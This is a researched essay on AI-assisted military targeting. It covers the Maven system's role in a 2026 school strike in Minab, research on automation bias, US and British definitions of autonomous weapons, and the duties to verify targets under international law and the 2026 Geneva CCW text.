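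Maven was also not very good at recognising objects, at least in the past. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 per cent. Those figures are too old to describe the version American forces used in Iran, and a misread image did not cause their strike on a school.

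### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. A land-attack Tomahawk flies to a place that people have chosen, so the missiles' sensors did not select the school.

Almost everything known about the cause comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation. Cohen writes in the CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had had the findings since April. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described a plan to withhold the findings until after the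 midterm elections.

The error began with outdated intelligence. The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images described in a Washington Post report published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show that it had been walled off by 2015 and had separate entrances by early 2016. The American targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database.

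News reports also blame outdated imagery. Newer pictures existed, but the people reviewing the target did not use them. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Albergotti explains that reviewers would have looked over the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Unless they compared old and new photographs, they had little reason to doubt the record.

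*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), citing CNN, reports that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts that some Iranian records needed checking again. Senior commanders set the alerts aside. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the school strike. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* identifies the two databases that held the old intelligence, one of them a newer AI-powered platform intended to replace the other.

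Much of the intelligence behind the first day's targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated the information on mobile and more dangerous sites first. That is sensible for missile launchers, which may have moved, but the use of a building can also change, for example when it becomes a school.

Old records are especially dangerous when an army uses hundreds of them at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a building has a 1 per cent chance each year of changing its use. Nearly 10 per cent of ten-year-old records would then be wrong, or about 48 in every 500, and some of those buildings would now be homes, clinics or schools. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so even a small share of bad records could have led to several mistaken strikes.

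The Pentagon had also dismissed most of the staff whose job was to look for such mistakes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its civilian-protection teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was routine but not compulsory, and it might not have identified the school.

The role of the software is the least certain part of this account. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. If Maven did not check for these problems, staff could not infer anything about the site from the absence of a warning. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. It has an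 obvious interest in saying so, but people familiar with its contracts also said that the government is mainly responsible for the data.

None of this shows that AI chose the school. Staff entered the site into Maven under its old classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. The software may have moved it up the list, but the mistake was already in the record. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who maintained the lists. These accounts date from March, before the fuller findings about reliance on Maven. Klare calls the list "AI-generated" but also writes that AI's role in the strike is unclear. Central Command declined to comment on AI's role.

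The causes are hard to rank because no investigation is available. The mistake could not have happened without the old record, because the military would have removed the site from the list if it had known it was a school. The ignored alerts matter almost as much, since they gave commanders a chance to discover the mistake. Reliance on Maven probably made the mistake harder to notice, but the evidence for this is a few officials' descriptions of what their colleagues expected.

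### How people treat a machine's advice

In the Minab case, some staff expected too much of Maven, while senior commanders wrongly disregarded alerts in another system. Researchers who study how people respond to advice from machines have found a similar mix of automation bias and distrust.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, and for the opposite tendency to distrust it. In their experiment, published in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The results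 also depended on the difficulty of the task and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

This suggests that a short introduction to a system may be worse than none if it gives people confidence without teaching them where the system fails. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's figure of more than 100,000 users by September. If many of them have learned only how to operate the system, they could be in the group most likely to trust it too much. But the study's participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no commander waiting for an answer and no lives at risk if they were wrong.

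Sharkey cited an experiment by Mary Cummings in arguing against human approval. The experiment is closer to the work of a targeting cell, but its operators supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight, which is a different task from checking names on a list for 20 seconds each.

Armed forces could test whether reviewers can tell correct targets from wrong ones. During exercises, they could add known errors to a list without telling the reviewers which entries were wrong, then count how many errors and how many correct entries the reviewers rejected. Suppose 10 per cent of a list is wrong. If reviewers rejected nine in ten of the errors and one in ten of the correct entries, about 1.2 per cent of the remaining list would be wrong. If they rejected both at the same rate, the share would stay at 10 per cent, however many entries they removed.

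### Is a person who approves a target also selecting it?

Many critics think a person who approves targets quickly is merely passing on the machine's choice. Fortune (2026) quotes Craig Jones, author of a book on military lawyers, as saying that AI recommends targets faster, in some ways, than "the speed of thought". Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, told The National that approval could become "a mere formality". Defense One (2026) argues that Maven lets the targeting process run faster than people can check the steps between generating a target and selecting it.

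The objection cannot rest on speed alone, because the gunner in the first tank attack may also decide in a few seconds. But the gunner is looking at the tank, while an officer who sees a name, a high score and the word "male" has no comparable way to find out that the software is wrong. The officer may be free to refuse, but would have no grounds for refusing one man on the list and not another.

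The other position is that a person who can check a proposal and refuse it has selected the target. Defense One notes that Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets, and the Israeli military says its officers decide. A good argument for this position is that commanders have always chosen from lists that somebody else drew up. If a scout reports fifty possible targets and the commander examines them and rejects ten, nobody would say that the scout selected the other forty. Replacing the scout with software does not change that, so long as the commander really examines the targets.

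Software could also improve the examination of targets. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have missed the school, because it can take in far more information than human analysts. Reuters reported that a scan of Iranian business listings found the school. Image software can also compare satellite photographs for small changes. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function has already caught some anomalies.

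This is plausible, but it is a prediction about what software would have done. An ordinary internet search could also have found the school, and nobody seems to have done one. Another warning might not have saved the school either, since commanders had already set warnings aside, so the value of a better check depends on what commanders must do when it finds something.

It also depends on how they use the time the software saves. If Maven cuts three hours of preparation to ten minutes, staff could spend the rest verifying each site. In February the administration wanted an overwhelming attack, so the time seems to have gone into striking more targets. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, warned of becoming too reliant on the machine's output and "short-circuiting critical human review".

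Adding people to the process helps only if they have different information. Five reviewers who each have an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing an error will all miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. If all five consult the same database entry, they may all repeat its mistake. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally review American targets, but a lawyer who is told that a building is a naval headquarters will assess the attack on that assumption.

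A fair test of whether a person selected a target is therefore whether they had information with which to question the proposal and a real opportunity to reject it. The Israeli officers who said they checked only a target's sex fail this test. If their account is accurate, Lavender and whoever set the cut-off score in effect selected most of the people on the list. The army would still be responsible, because it decided to let officers approve names in this way.

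In the Minab strike, by contrast, people had put the site on the target list, and other people kept it there after they could have discovered the school. They selected the building believing it was something else. Requiring a human decision would not have prevented this error, because people had already made several such decisions.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The armed forces could guard against a repeat by forbidding anyone to approve a fixed target with an expired record until an analyst has checked the record against a recent photograph. They would also need a way to get warnings like the analyst's 2019 note to the person approving the strike. In July the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked the Pentagon what formal procedures it has for analysts to report concerns about a target and for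 others to review the target afterwards.

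## How the United States and Britain define the point of selection

American policy allows weapons that select targets by themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for Congress. Defense One's statement that Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets is therefore too broad. The policy defines when a person has selected a target and puts extra checks on some weapons that select their own.

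Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, signed the first version of the US Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09*, in November 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect in January 2023. Britain's definition of autonomy was so strict that probably no existing weapon met it.

### What counts as selecting a target

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, used the phrase "human operator". The change makes little difference, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. A weapon is still autonomous under this definition if an operator watches it and can override it.

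A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Target selection means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement.

Because a target can be a group, a crew that picks out a column of ten tanks has selected its target, even if a missile's sensor then determines which tank it hits. By this definition, the B-52 crews who dropped 240 skeets on an Iraqi column in 2003 would also have selected their target, although nobody assigned any skeet to a particular tank.

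Until 2023 the directive did not define "specific target group", so a commander might have argued that "enemy tanks" was one. Under the revised version, a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a general class of target or a particular model of tank does not. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, called this the revision's most significant clarification because it bears directly on what an autonomous weapon is (Scharre 2023, in *Noteworthy*).

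The directive's two main definitions still overlap, because it defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what someone intends them to do. A missile that can search for tanks meets both definitions if an army intends to fire it only at tanks its crews have already found. The directive has a special clause for such missiles.

### A missile that finds its target after launch

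Some missiles detect their target only after launch, when the seeker switches on near the end of the flight. The directive counts such a missile as semi-autonomous if its users rely on procedures that "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the area the seeker can sense when it switches on are those an operator has selected.

The clause sensibly distinguishes a missile fired at a tank just behind a ridge from a drone that hunts for tanks all day. It also makes the category depend on the user's procedures as well as the hardware, so the same missile could be semi-autonomous in one attack and autonomous in the next.

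The clause works well for the missile that searches a 500-metre square for less than a minute. Suppose the commander reported the tank five minutes before the search, and the tank was alone and has not moved. If other vehicles that could match the profile enter the square on average once every two hours, the chance that none has entered by the end of a one-minute search is about 95 per cent. Even if a second tank has entered and the missile hits that one, the missile would still count as semi-autonomous under the directive, because the clause concerns what the procedures made likely, not how the attack turned out.

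The drone that patrols a district for six hours and attacks any tank is clearly autonomous, since "any tank" is a general class. If the commander instead orders it to attack a particular enemy tank battalion somewhere in the district, the target is a specific group, and the directive doesn't limit how far apart the group's members may be. Whether the drone is then semi-autonomous depends on the procedures.

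No procedure could make a good result likely over such an area. If the district covers 100 square kilometres, 400 times the area of the small square, and traffic grows in proportion, 200 other vehicles enter every hour. The chance that none enters in the first minute is under 4 per cent, and there would already be traffic in the district. However, the clause requires users only to *maximise* the probability and sets no minimum. An officer who chose the quietest hours and the emptiest roads could claim to have done so even if the probability was still tiny.

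The words "when the seeker activates" cause a second difficulty. One check is enough for a missile whose seeker runs for a few seconds, but a drone's seeker may stay on for hours while the drone flies over new ground. Read literally, the clause would be satisfied if the drone switched on its seeker above a field that held only the selected battalion, whatever it flew over afterwards. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this.

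The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which the Navy retired long before the directive existed, is the most awkward case. Planning its path to avoid detecting other ships sounds very much like a procedure for maximising the probability, yet in the simulation from the 1980s, the intended ship took only 22 per cent of the hits. If the crews had named a whole Soviet flotilla as the target, and every enemy ship in the simulation had belonged to it, the figure would have been 90 per cent, even though the missiles would have struck the same ships.

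### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from the operator. The 2012 version limited only the time, and the revision added the area. Scharre rightly concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in either, but the commander sets the bounds, so a six-hour search of a whole district complies if that is what the commander intended.

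The best-known requirement is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and American diplomats have relied on the phrase in international talks. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon, the place and the type of fighting. People must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they do not have to control it by hand.

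Some flexibility is reasonable, because a ship's gun firing at missiles over open water needs less human judgement for each shot than a drone over a town. But a user who sends a drone to search a district for six hours has also decided how, when, where and why to use it, and the phrase alone does not show whether that is enough human judgement. It also sets no minimum for any type of weapon. Campaigners have asked instead for "meaningful human control", which would be a stronger safeguard if states could agree on what it required.

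The directive's rules on design have more substance. The controls must clearly show operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. That rule addresses the kind of confusion that led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003. Relevant staff must also be able to understand and audit the technology.

Other wording became softer in 2023. Testing once had to "ensure" that a weapon would work as expected, and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will. The revision also explains that minimising failures means reducing them to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. The new wording may be more honest, since every weapon fails sometimes, but the directive gives no acceptable failure rate.

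### Which weapons senior officials must review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development starts, and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part at both stages, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Among other things, they check that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to things the weapon is not meant to hit, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

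The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels.
- Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force.

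The last three exemptions cover only attacks on equipment. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons that target people, but they would need the three officials' approval.

The revision widened the exemptions for defensive weapons. Scharre explains that under the old rules, people had to be in the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. They can now supervise it over a network. An automatic defence system on an uncrewed ship also no longer needs special approval, even if it is not responding to a sudden or massed attack. These exemptions depend on human supervision, which failed in the Patriot losses, and remote supervision also needs a working link.

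In other respects the 2023 version is stricter. A non-autonomous weapon that is modified to select its own targets now counts as a new autonomous weapon. A software update that turned a drone with target lock into one that searched for tanks would therefore require a review. A weapon that has already passed review needs another if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". In 2012 the three reviewing officials had to request a waiver together, but now one of them can request it alone. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited the waiver in criticising the revision, and questioned whether anyone had ever carried out a review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. Asked again in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual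 weapons.

There may have been no reviews for seven years because nobody had proposed a weapon that needed one, because officials had classed their weapons as semi-autonomous, or because they had never checked whether a review was needed. Until 2023, the Pentagon's purchasing process did not require anyone to check. Officials must now document why a weapon is exempt.

Confusion may also have kept some officials from building weapons the policy allows. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes an army colonel developing defences against drones who thought the directive forbade a kind of autonomy it expressly exempts. Much of the revision was meant to prevent such mistakes. It added a flow chart and a working group to advise officials, and Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 without major new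 limits. The Pentagon's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), also described the core as unchanged.

Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify lawmakers of any waiver, report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the directive.

### The April 2026 doctrine and the overdue directive

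In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon did not announce the change or publish the document, but Bloomberg News obtained a copy and described it in June, in a report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future contrasts current systems, in which "a human initiates actions", with later ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

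The doctrine also warns that AI in targeting "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and that forces must avoid relying too much on AI's output without human oversight. Commanders remain responsible under the doctrine, which calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

How large a change this is remains unclear. If the "action" is firing a weapon, the doctrine describes what the directive already classes as an autonomous weapon under an operator's supervision. Patriot has worked that way in automatic mode for decades. If the action is only moving a camera or adding a building to a list, no weapon has selected a target. Using supervised weapons for attack as well as defence would be the more important change, and under the 2023 directive it would usually require a senior review.

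A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The doctrine's chapter is about the future, so it does not contradict the official's statement. But the official was speaking only about AI, and a Patriot battery in automatic mode can select and strike a target whether or not its computer counts as AI.

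On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it orders the secretary of war (the administration's name for the defence secretary) to issue an updated directive on autonomy in weapons. A summary by Small Wars Journal (2026) and the law firm Crowell & Moring both give a deadline of 90 days, which fell on 3 September. The Small Wars Journal summary adds that the Pentagon must review the directive every year and ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command.

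The 2023 directive appears to be the latest public version as of early December. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that a new command for drones and other uncrewed weapons should begin operating by October 2027, but did not mention a revised directive. The Pentagon could have issued one privately, as it did the targeting doctrine, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

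The reported instruction about the chain of command concerns who may authorise a weapon. It would not settle whether a person or a sensor has to pick the target, so the new directive could tighten the rules on authorisation without changing those on target selection. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

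The Pentagon also had a dispute in February with Anthropic, whose AI it uses on classified networks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that people should make the final decision to use force. The directive has no separate category of "fully autonomous" weapon, so a contract that used the term would have to define it.

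### Britain's machine that understands intent

In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The same document said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood (2026) quote both passages in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* and argue that the definition seems designed to let the government reject such weapons without giving anything up.

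They are probably right about the definition's effect, whatever the ministry's motive. To understand intent, a machine would have to grasp what its commander wanted to achieve, perhaps well enough to see that a tank was no longer worth attacking. Neither a mine nor a Harpy does this. RAF crews had fired a salvo of radar-guided Brimstones that found their own targets near Sebha, but six years later Britain could truthfully say that it had no autonomous weapons under this definition.

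A newer air power doctrine replaced the document in 2022 and relaxed the definition, though the new definition was still narrower than the American one. The new doctrine states that Britain has no "armed autonomous aircraft systems" and does not intend to develop them. This assurance is also limited, because it refers to aircraft and a missile need not count as an aircraft.

Semafor, summarising the *Financial Times*, reported in June 2026 that British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose targets. One official argued that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries are having similar debates. These are anonymous accounts of a discussion, and Britain may still keep the rule.

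How much dropping the rule would change depends on what "choose" means. If choosing a column of tanks is enough, the rule already allows a missile to pick one tank from the column, and dropping it would mainly let weapons search for targets that nobody has found. If a person has to choose each vehicle, the rule is much stricter and hard to reconcile with Brimstone's radar mode.

### How a definition can make weapons disappear

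Lundgren and Wood call the American definition of an autonomous weapon the "standard view". The definition applies no matter how simple the weapon's technology is. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch hold the same view, and the description that states agreed on in Geneva in 2026 largely follows it. The "demanding view" adds conditions, such as the British requirement that the machine understand intent.

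The choice of view determines whether a debate about autonomous weapons is about existing weapons or future ones. The table applies three wordings to weapons that armies already have. The classifications under the directive are inferences from its text.

| Weapon and use | Standard view, read literally | US directive (2023) | British wording (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | Autonomous | Not covered | Not autonomous |
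| BONUS shell fired at a column that a drone has just filmed | Autonomous | Probably semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base | Autonomous | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Not autonomous |
| Harpy searching a region for radars | Autonomous | Autonomous, needs senior review | Not autonomous |

The British wording excludes every weapon in the table from the definition of autonomous weapons. A minister could therefore support a complete ban on autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon in the table, and the performance record of these weapons, including the Patriot losses, would no longer seem relevant to the debate. The American directive starts from the standard view, but it also excludes some weapons from the debate by leaving out mines and classing some searching missiles as semi-autonomous.

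Opponents of these weapons can also benefit from a demanding definition. Lundgren and Wood examine Taddeo and Blanchard's (2022) definition of an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states and may be able to change some of its own rules. They object that nobody could adequately test a weapon that rewrote its own rules during use, so it would be unlawful by definition. Anyone who accepted the definition would therefore have to support a ban before debating whether one was justified.

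This objection is sound for definitions that require such learning, but Taddeo and Blanchard write only that the weapon "may" have this ability. They do require that it change its internal states in pursuit of a goal, but this is a modest requirement if taken literally, and Patriot's computer arguably meets it when it reclassifies a track. Their definition might therefore include more existing weapons than Lundgren and Wood suggest.

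The standard view also has faults. Lundgren and Wood point out that, read literally, it covers attack dogs, even human soldiers, and perhaps a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda. Careful drafting can exclude these cases. The more serious problem is that one term covers both mines and missile-armed drones, which need quite different rules.

Their solution is to start with a broad base definition, limited to machines, and add terms for particular purposes, such as whether a weapon targets people or only equipment. Legislators could add the size of the search area and the duration of the search in the same way. A government could still choose additions that exempt its own weapons from a rule, but it would first have to acknowledge that those weapons are autonomous.

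## The Geneva text of 2026 and the duty to verify a target

Whatever a government calls a weapon, the person who uses it must follow the law on attacks. The main rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must not launch the attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

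Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that customary international law contains the same duty to verify. The duty therefore also applies to states that have not joined the protocol.

A gunner who sees a tank can verify that tank. The user of a weapon that searches for targets knows only a target profile and an area, so it is less clear what the user has to verify, and when.

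### Verifying a target that nobody has found yet

Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and establishing which particular person or object is the target. The division of these tasks between people and machines differs between two of the hypothetical tank attacks.

| Task | Missile searching a 500-metre square for under a minute | Drone searching a district for six hours |
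|---|---|---|
| Gather information | The user, from a recent report | Mostly the drone's sensors, after launch |
| Judge its reliability | The user, who knows how old the report is | The user, but only from tests of the sensors |
| Decide whether the target is military | The user, for the tank in the report | The user, for enemy tanks in general |
| Establish which object it is | The missile, if there is more than one tank | The drone |

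The drone's user can establish in advance that enemy tanks are military objectives. Sari argues that the user must also verify the actual object the weapon attacks, and that this duty continues until the object has been identified. The user therefore can't complete the verification at activation. The user can't finish weighing civilian harm then either, because that requires judging whether an attack on a military objective would cause excessive harm, and the user must first know what the objective is.

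The ICRC position paper of October 2025 starts instead from the question of who has to obey the law. States and armed groups can act only through people, and some of the rules expressly address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC concludes that commanders and fighters must themselves determine whether an attack is lawful, though machines may carry out technical tasks. Sari reads a later edition of the paper as requiring the user to finish verifying the target before launching the weapon.

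The two positions therefore differ on whether a user can ever finish verifying before launch. The ICRC holds that a user who can't judge the whole attack in advance must not begin it, while Sari argues that part of the duty to verify always remains after activation when a weapon is searching for any member of a category.

Sari's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because the rule protects the people and objects that an attack actually hits. But it leaves open who completes the verification. A supervisor with a live picture could do it. If nobody is watching, only the weapon is left to do it, and matching an object against a profile doesn't establish whether the soldiers who occupied a house yesterday are still there. Sari notes that a weapon carries far less processing capacity than a headquarters can use, so the weapon would do the last part of the verification with the most recent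 information but the least ability to interpret it.

The ICRC's position gives a commander a clearer instruction. It works well where everything that fits the profile is military by nature and no civilians are nearby, as with missiles over open water, but badly for a bridge or a house, whose status can change during the search. This may be one reason the ICRC also wants a rule that autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature. Such a rule would make it much easier to settle a target's legal status before launch, although the weapon could still mistake a lorry for a tank.

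The law requires only what is feasible, and once the drone has left, nobody can inspect a tank before the drone finds it. Before launch, however, it may have been feasible to search a smaller area, to end the search sooner or to use a drone with a video link. The duty to cancel an attack has a similar gap, since it applies when a problem "becomes apparent", and very little becomes apparent to a user who has no picture of the area. The duty would have little effect if an army could escape it by choosing not to look.

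### What the experts agreed in September

On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a set of elements for possible international rules. The group left open whether the rules would be binding. The United Nations disarmament office, UNODA, lists the document as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had joined the consensus.

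The group spent much of its time on how to describe the weapons. According to Sari, the group's June 2026 draft covered a combination of weapons and technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. The ICRC's definition uses only "select and engage".

The extra verb, "identify", caused a long argument. The drafters removed it in May 2025 and restored it later that year. Sari finds five meanings of the word in the discussions. It can mean detecting that something is there, confirming that it is the one object the user chose, matching it against a profile, writing the profile beforehand, or deciding that the object is a lawful target. The meaning matters because a weapon has to perform all three functions to fall under the description. If writing the profile counted as identifying the target, a manufacturer could say that a person had identified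 it, so the weapon was not autonomous.

The June draft closed this loophole. A weapon still counts as autonomous if people have determined only a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

Shortly before the text was due for adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood this part. According to an automatic transcript published by the UN, he said that a "specific group of targets" means one that those people have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, and not a category within which the weapon chooses what to attack. US Directive 3000.09 makes almost the same distinction between a particular formation of tanks and tanks in general.

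| | ICRC definition (2025) | Geneva description (June draft and the chair's statement) |
|---|---|---|
| What the weapon does | Selects and engages targets | Identifies, selects and engages a target |
| What counts | How the weapon functions after activation | What the weapon is capable of |
| A person sets only the target profile | Still autonomous | Still autonomous |
| A person picks a particular formation | Not addressed in these terms | Excluded |
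| Lethality | Not part of the definition | Part of the name |

In den Bosch also recorded that the description depends on what a system can do. The group had rejected proposals to base it on a system's purpose or primary function. A drone sold for target lock would still fall into the category if its software could also search for targets by itself.

This creates some tension with the exclusion for chosen targets, which depends on how people use a weapon in a particular attack. A dual-mode Brimstone is still able to search for any armoured vehicle when its crew guides it by laser. Judged on capability alone, it is always an autonomous weapon, but the exclusion should apply whenever the crew picks the target. The chair wanted states to read the provisions together, so the missile probably moves in and out of the category from one attack to the next.

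### The word "lethal"

The weapons in the Geneva talks are officially called "lethal autonomous weapon systems", and states have had trouble defining "lethal". The December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) contained a clause on "loss of life". Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the drafters had replaced "death" with this phrase and dropped their definition of "lethal".

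Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, objects that lethality is an effect of a weapon and not one of its characteristics. A Harpy that hits a radar while its crew is away may kill nobody, while the same attack an hour later may kill several people, even though the weapon and its method of choosing a target are identical. The phrase "loss of life" is also narrower than the law on attacks, which protects civilians from injury as well as death and protects civilian objects from damage. An autonomous weapon that blinds people or destroys an empty clinic raises the same questions about target selection as one that kills.

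The danger is that a state could claim its weapon falls outside the rules because it is meant to destroy equipment. In den Bosch's statement makes that claim harder to defend. He said that one subparagraph, apparently the one on lethality, concerns a system's effects, and that the description as a whole includes any system with the stated capability. "Lethal" is therefore a poor label, but it probably excludes few weapons if states accept his reading. Stop Killer Robots welcomed a similar clarification in an earlier draft, though it still wants the word removed from any treaty.

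### The limits in the text

In den Bosch presented the adopted text a week later at a meeting to prepare for the November conference. According to the transcript, the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he listed the following elements besides the description:

- International humanitarian law applies to these weapons, with related prohibitions and regulations.
- Control and human judgement are required to ensure that their use complies with the law, and the text specifies how people exercise them.
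- It must be possible to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.
- States should reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and people remain responsible and accountable.

He did not mention any fixed limit on the size of the area, the length of the search or the types of target. In 2023 the same group had recommended that states limit all of these "when necessary", without suggesting figures.

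In August, the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the prohibitions already in the draft and to add two limits on targets: a ban on targeting people directly and a restriction to objects that are military by nature. The last-minute changes that observers have described all weakened the text, so it is very unlikely that states added either limit.

The rule on human control leaves armed forces considerable discretion. Before the text was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood the text to allow autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", and not to require constant direct human control. It also said that the word "must" reflects only obligations that each state already has. On Türkiye's reading, the six-hour drone could comply if a commander had authorised the district, the time and the target profile in advance.

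### What American and Russian diplomats removed

On the last day of the talks, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the two countries' opposition had put an agreement in doubt. *The Washington Post* later described the final hours, drawing on documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to The Insider's summary, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours pressing for changes after the UN had switched off its cameras and observers from campaign groups had left the room. Each country had sent about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations.

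IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports the newspaper's main finding that the US and Russia forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. The Insider adds that they removed provisions requiring the weapons to work "predictably" and "reliably", and one on ethical considerations.

Other accounts support much of this. Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»* relays a list of the deletions compiled by Human Rights Watch, which followed the talks. The list includes predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and references to the design and development of weapons. Austria's delegate complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute, but named none of them. Human Rights Watch's list, as Politis gives it, does not mention the human review of targets, so the evidence for that deletion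 is thinner.

Taken literally, a requirement for a person to check every target before a strike would have prohibited autonomous weapons, because a weapon that waits for approval does not select and engage targets by itself. The ban would have covered any automatic defence that uses AI to pick out incoming missiles, which nobody has time to check. Armed forces therefore have an understandable reason to object, though a narrower clause could have exempted such defences.

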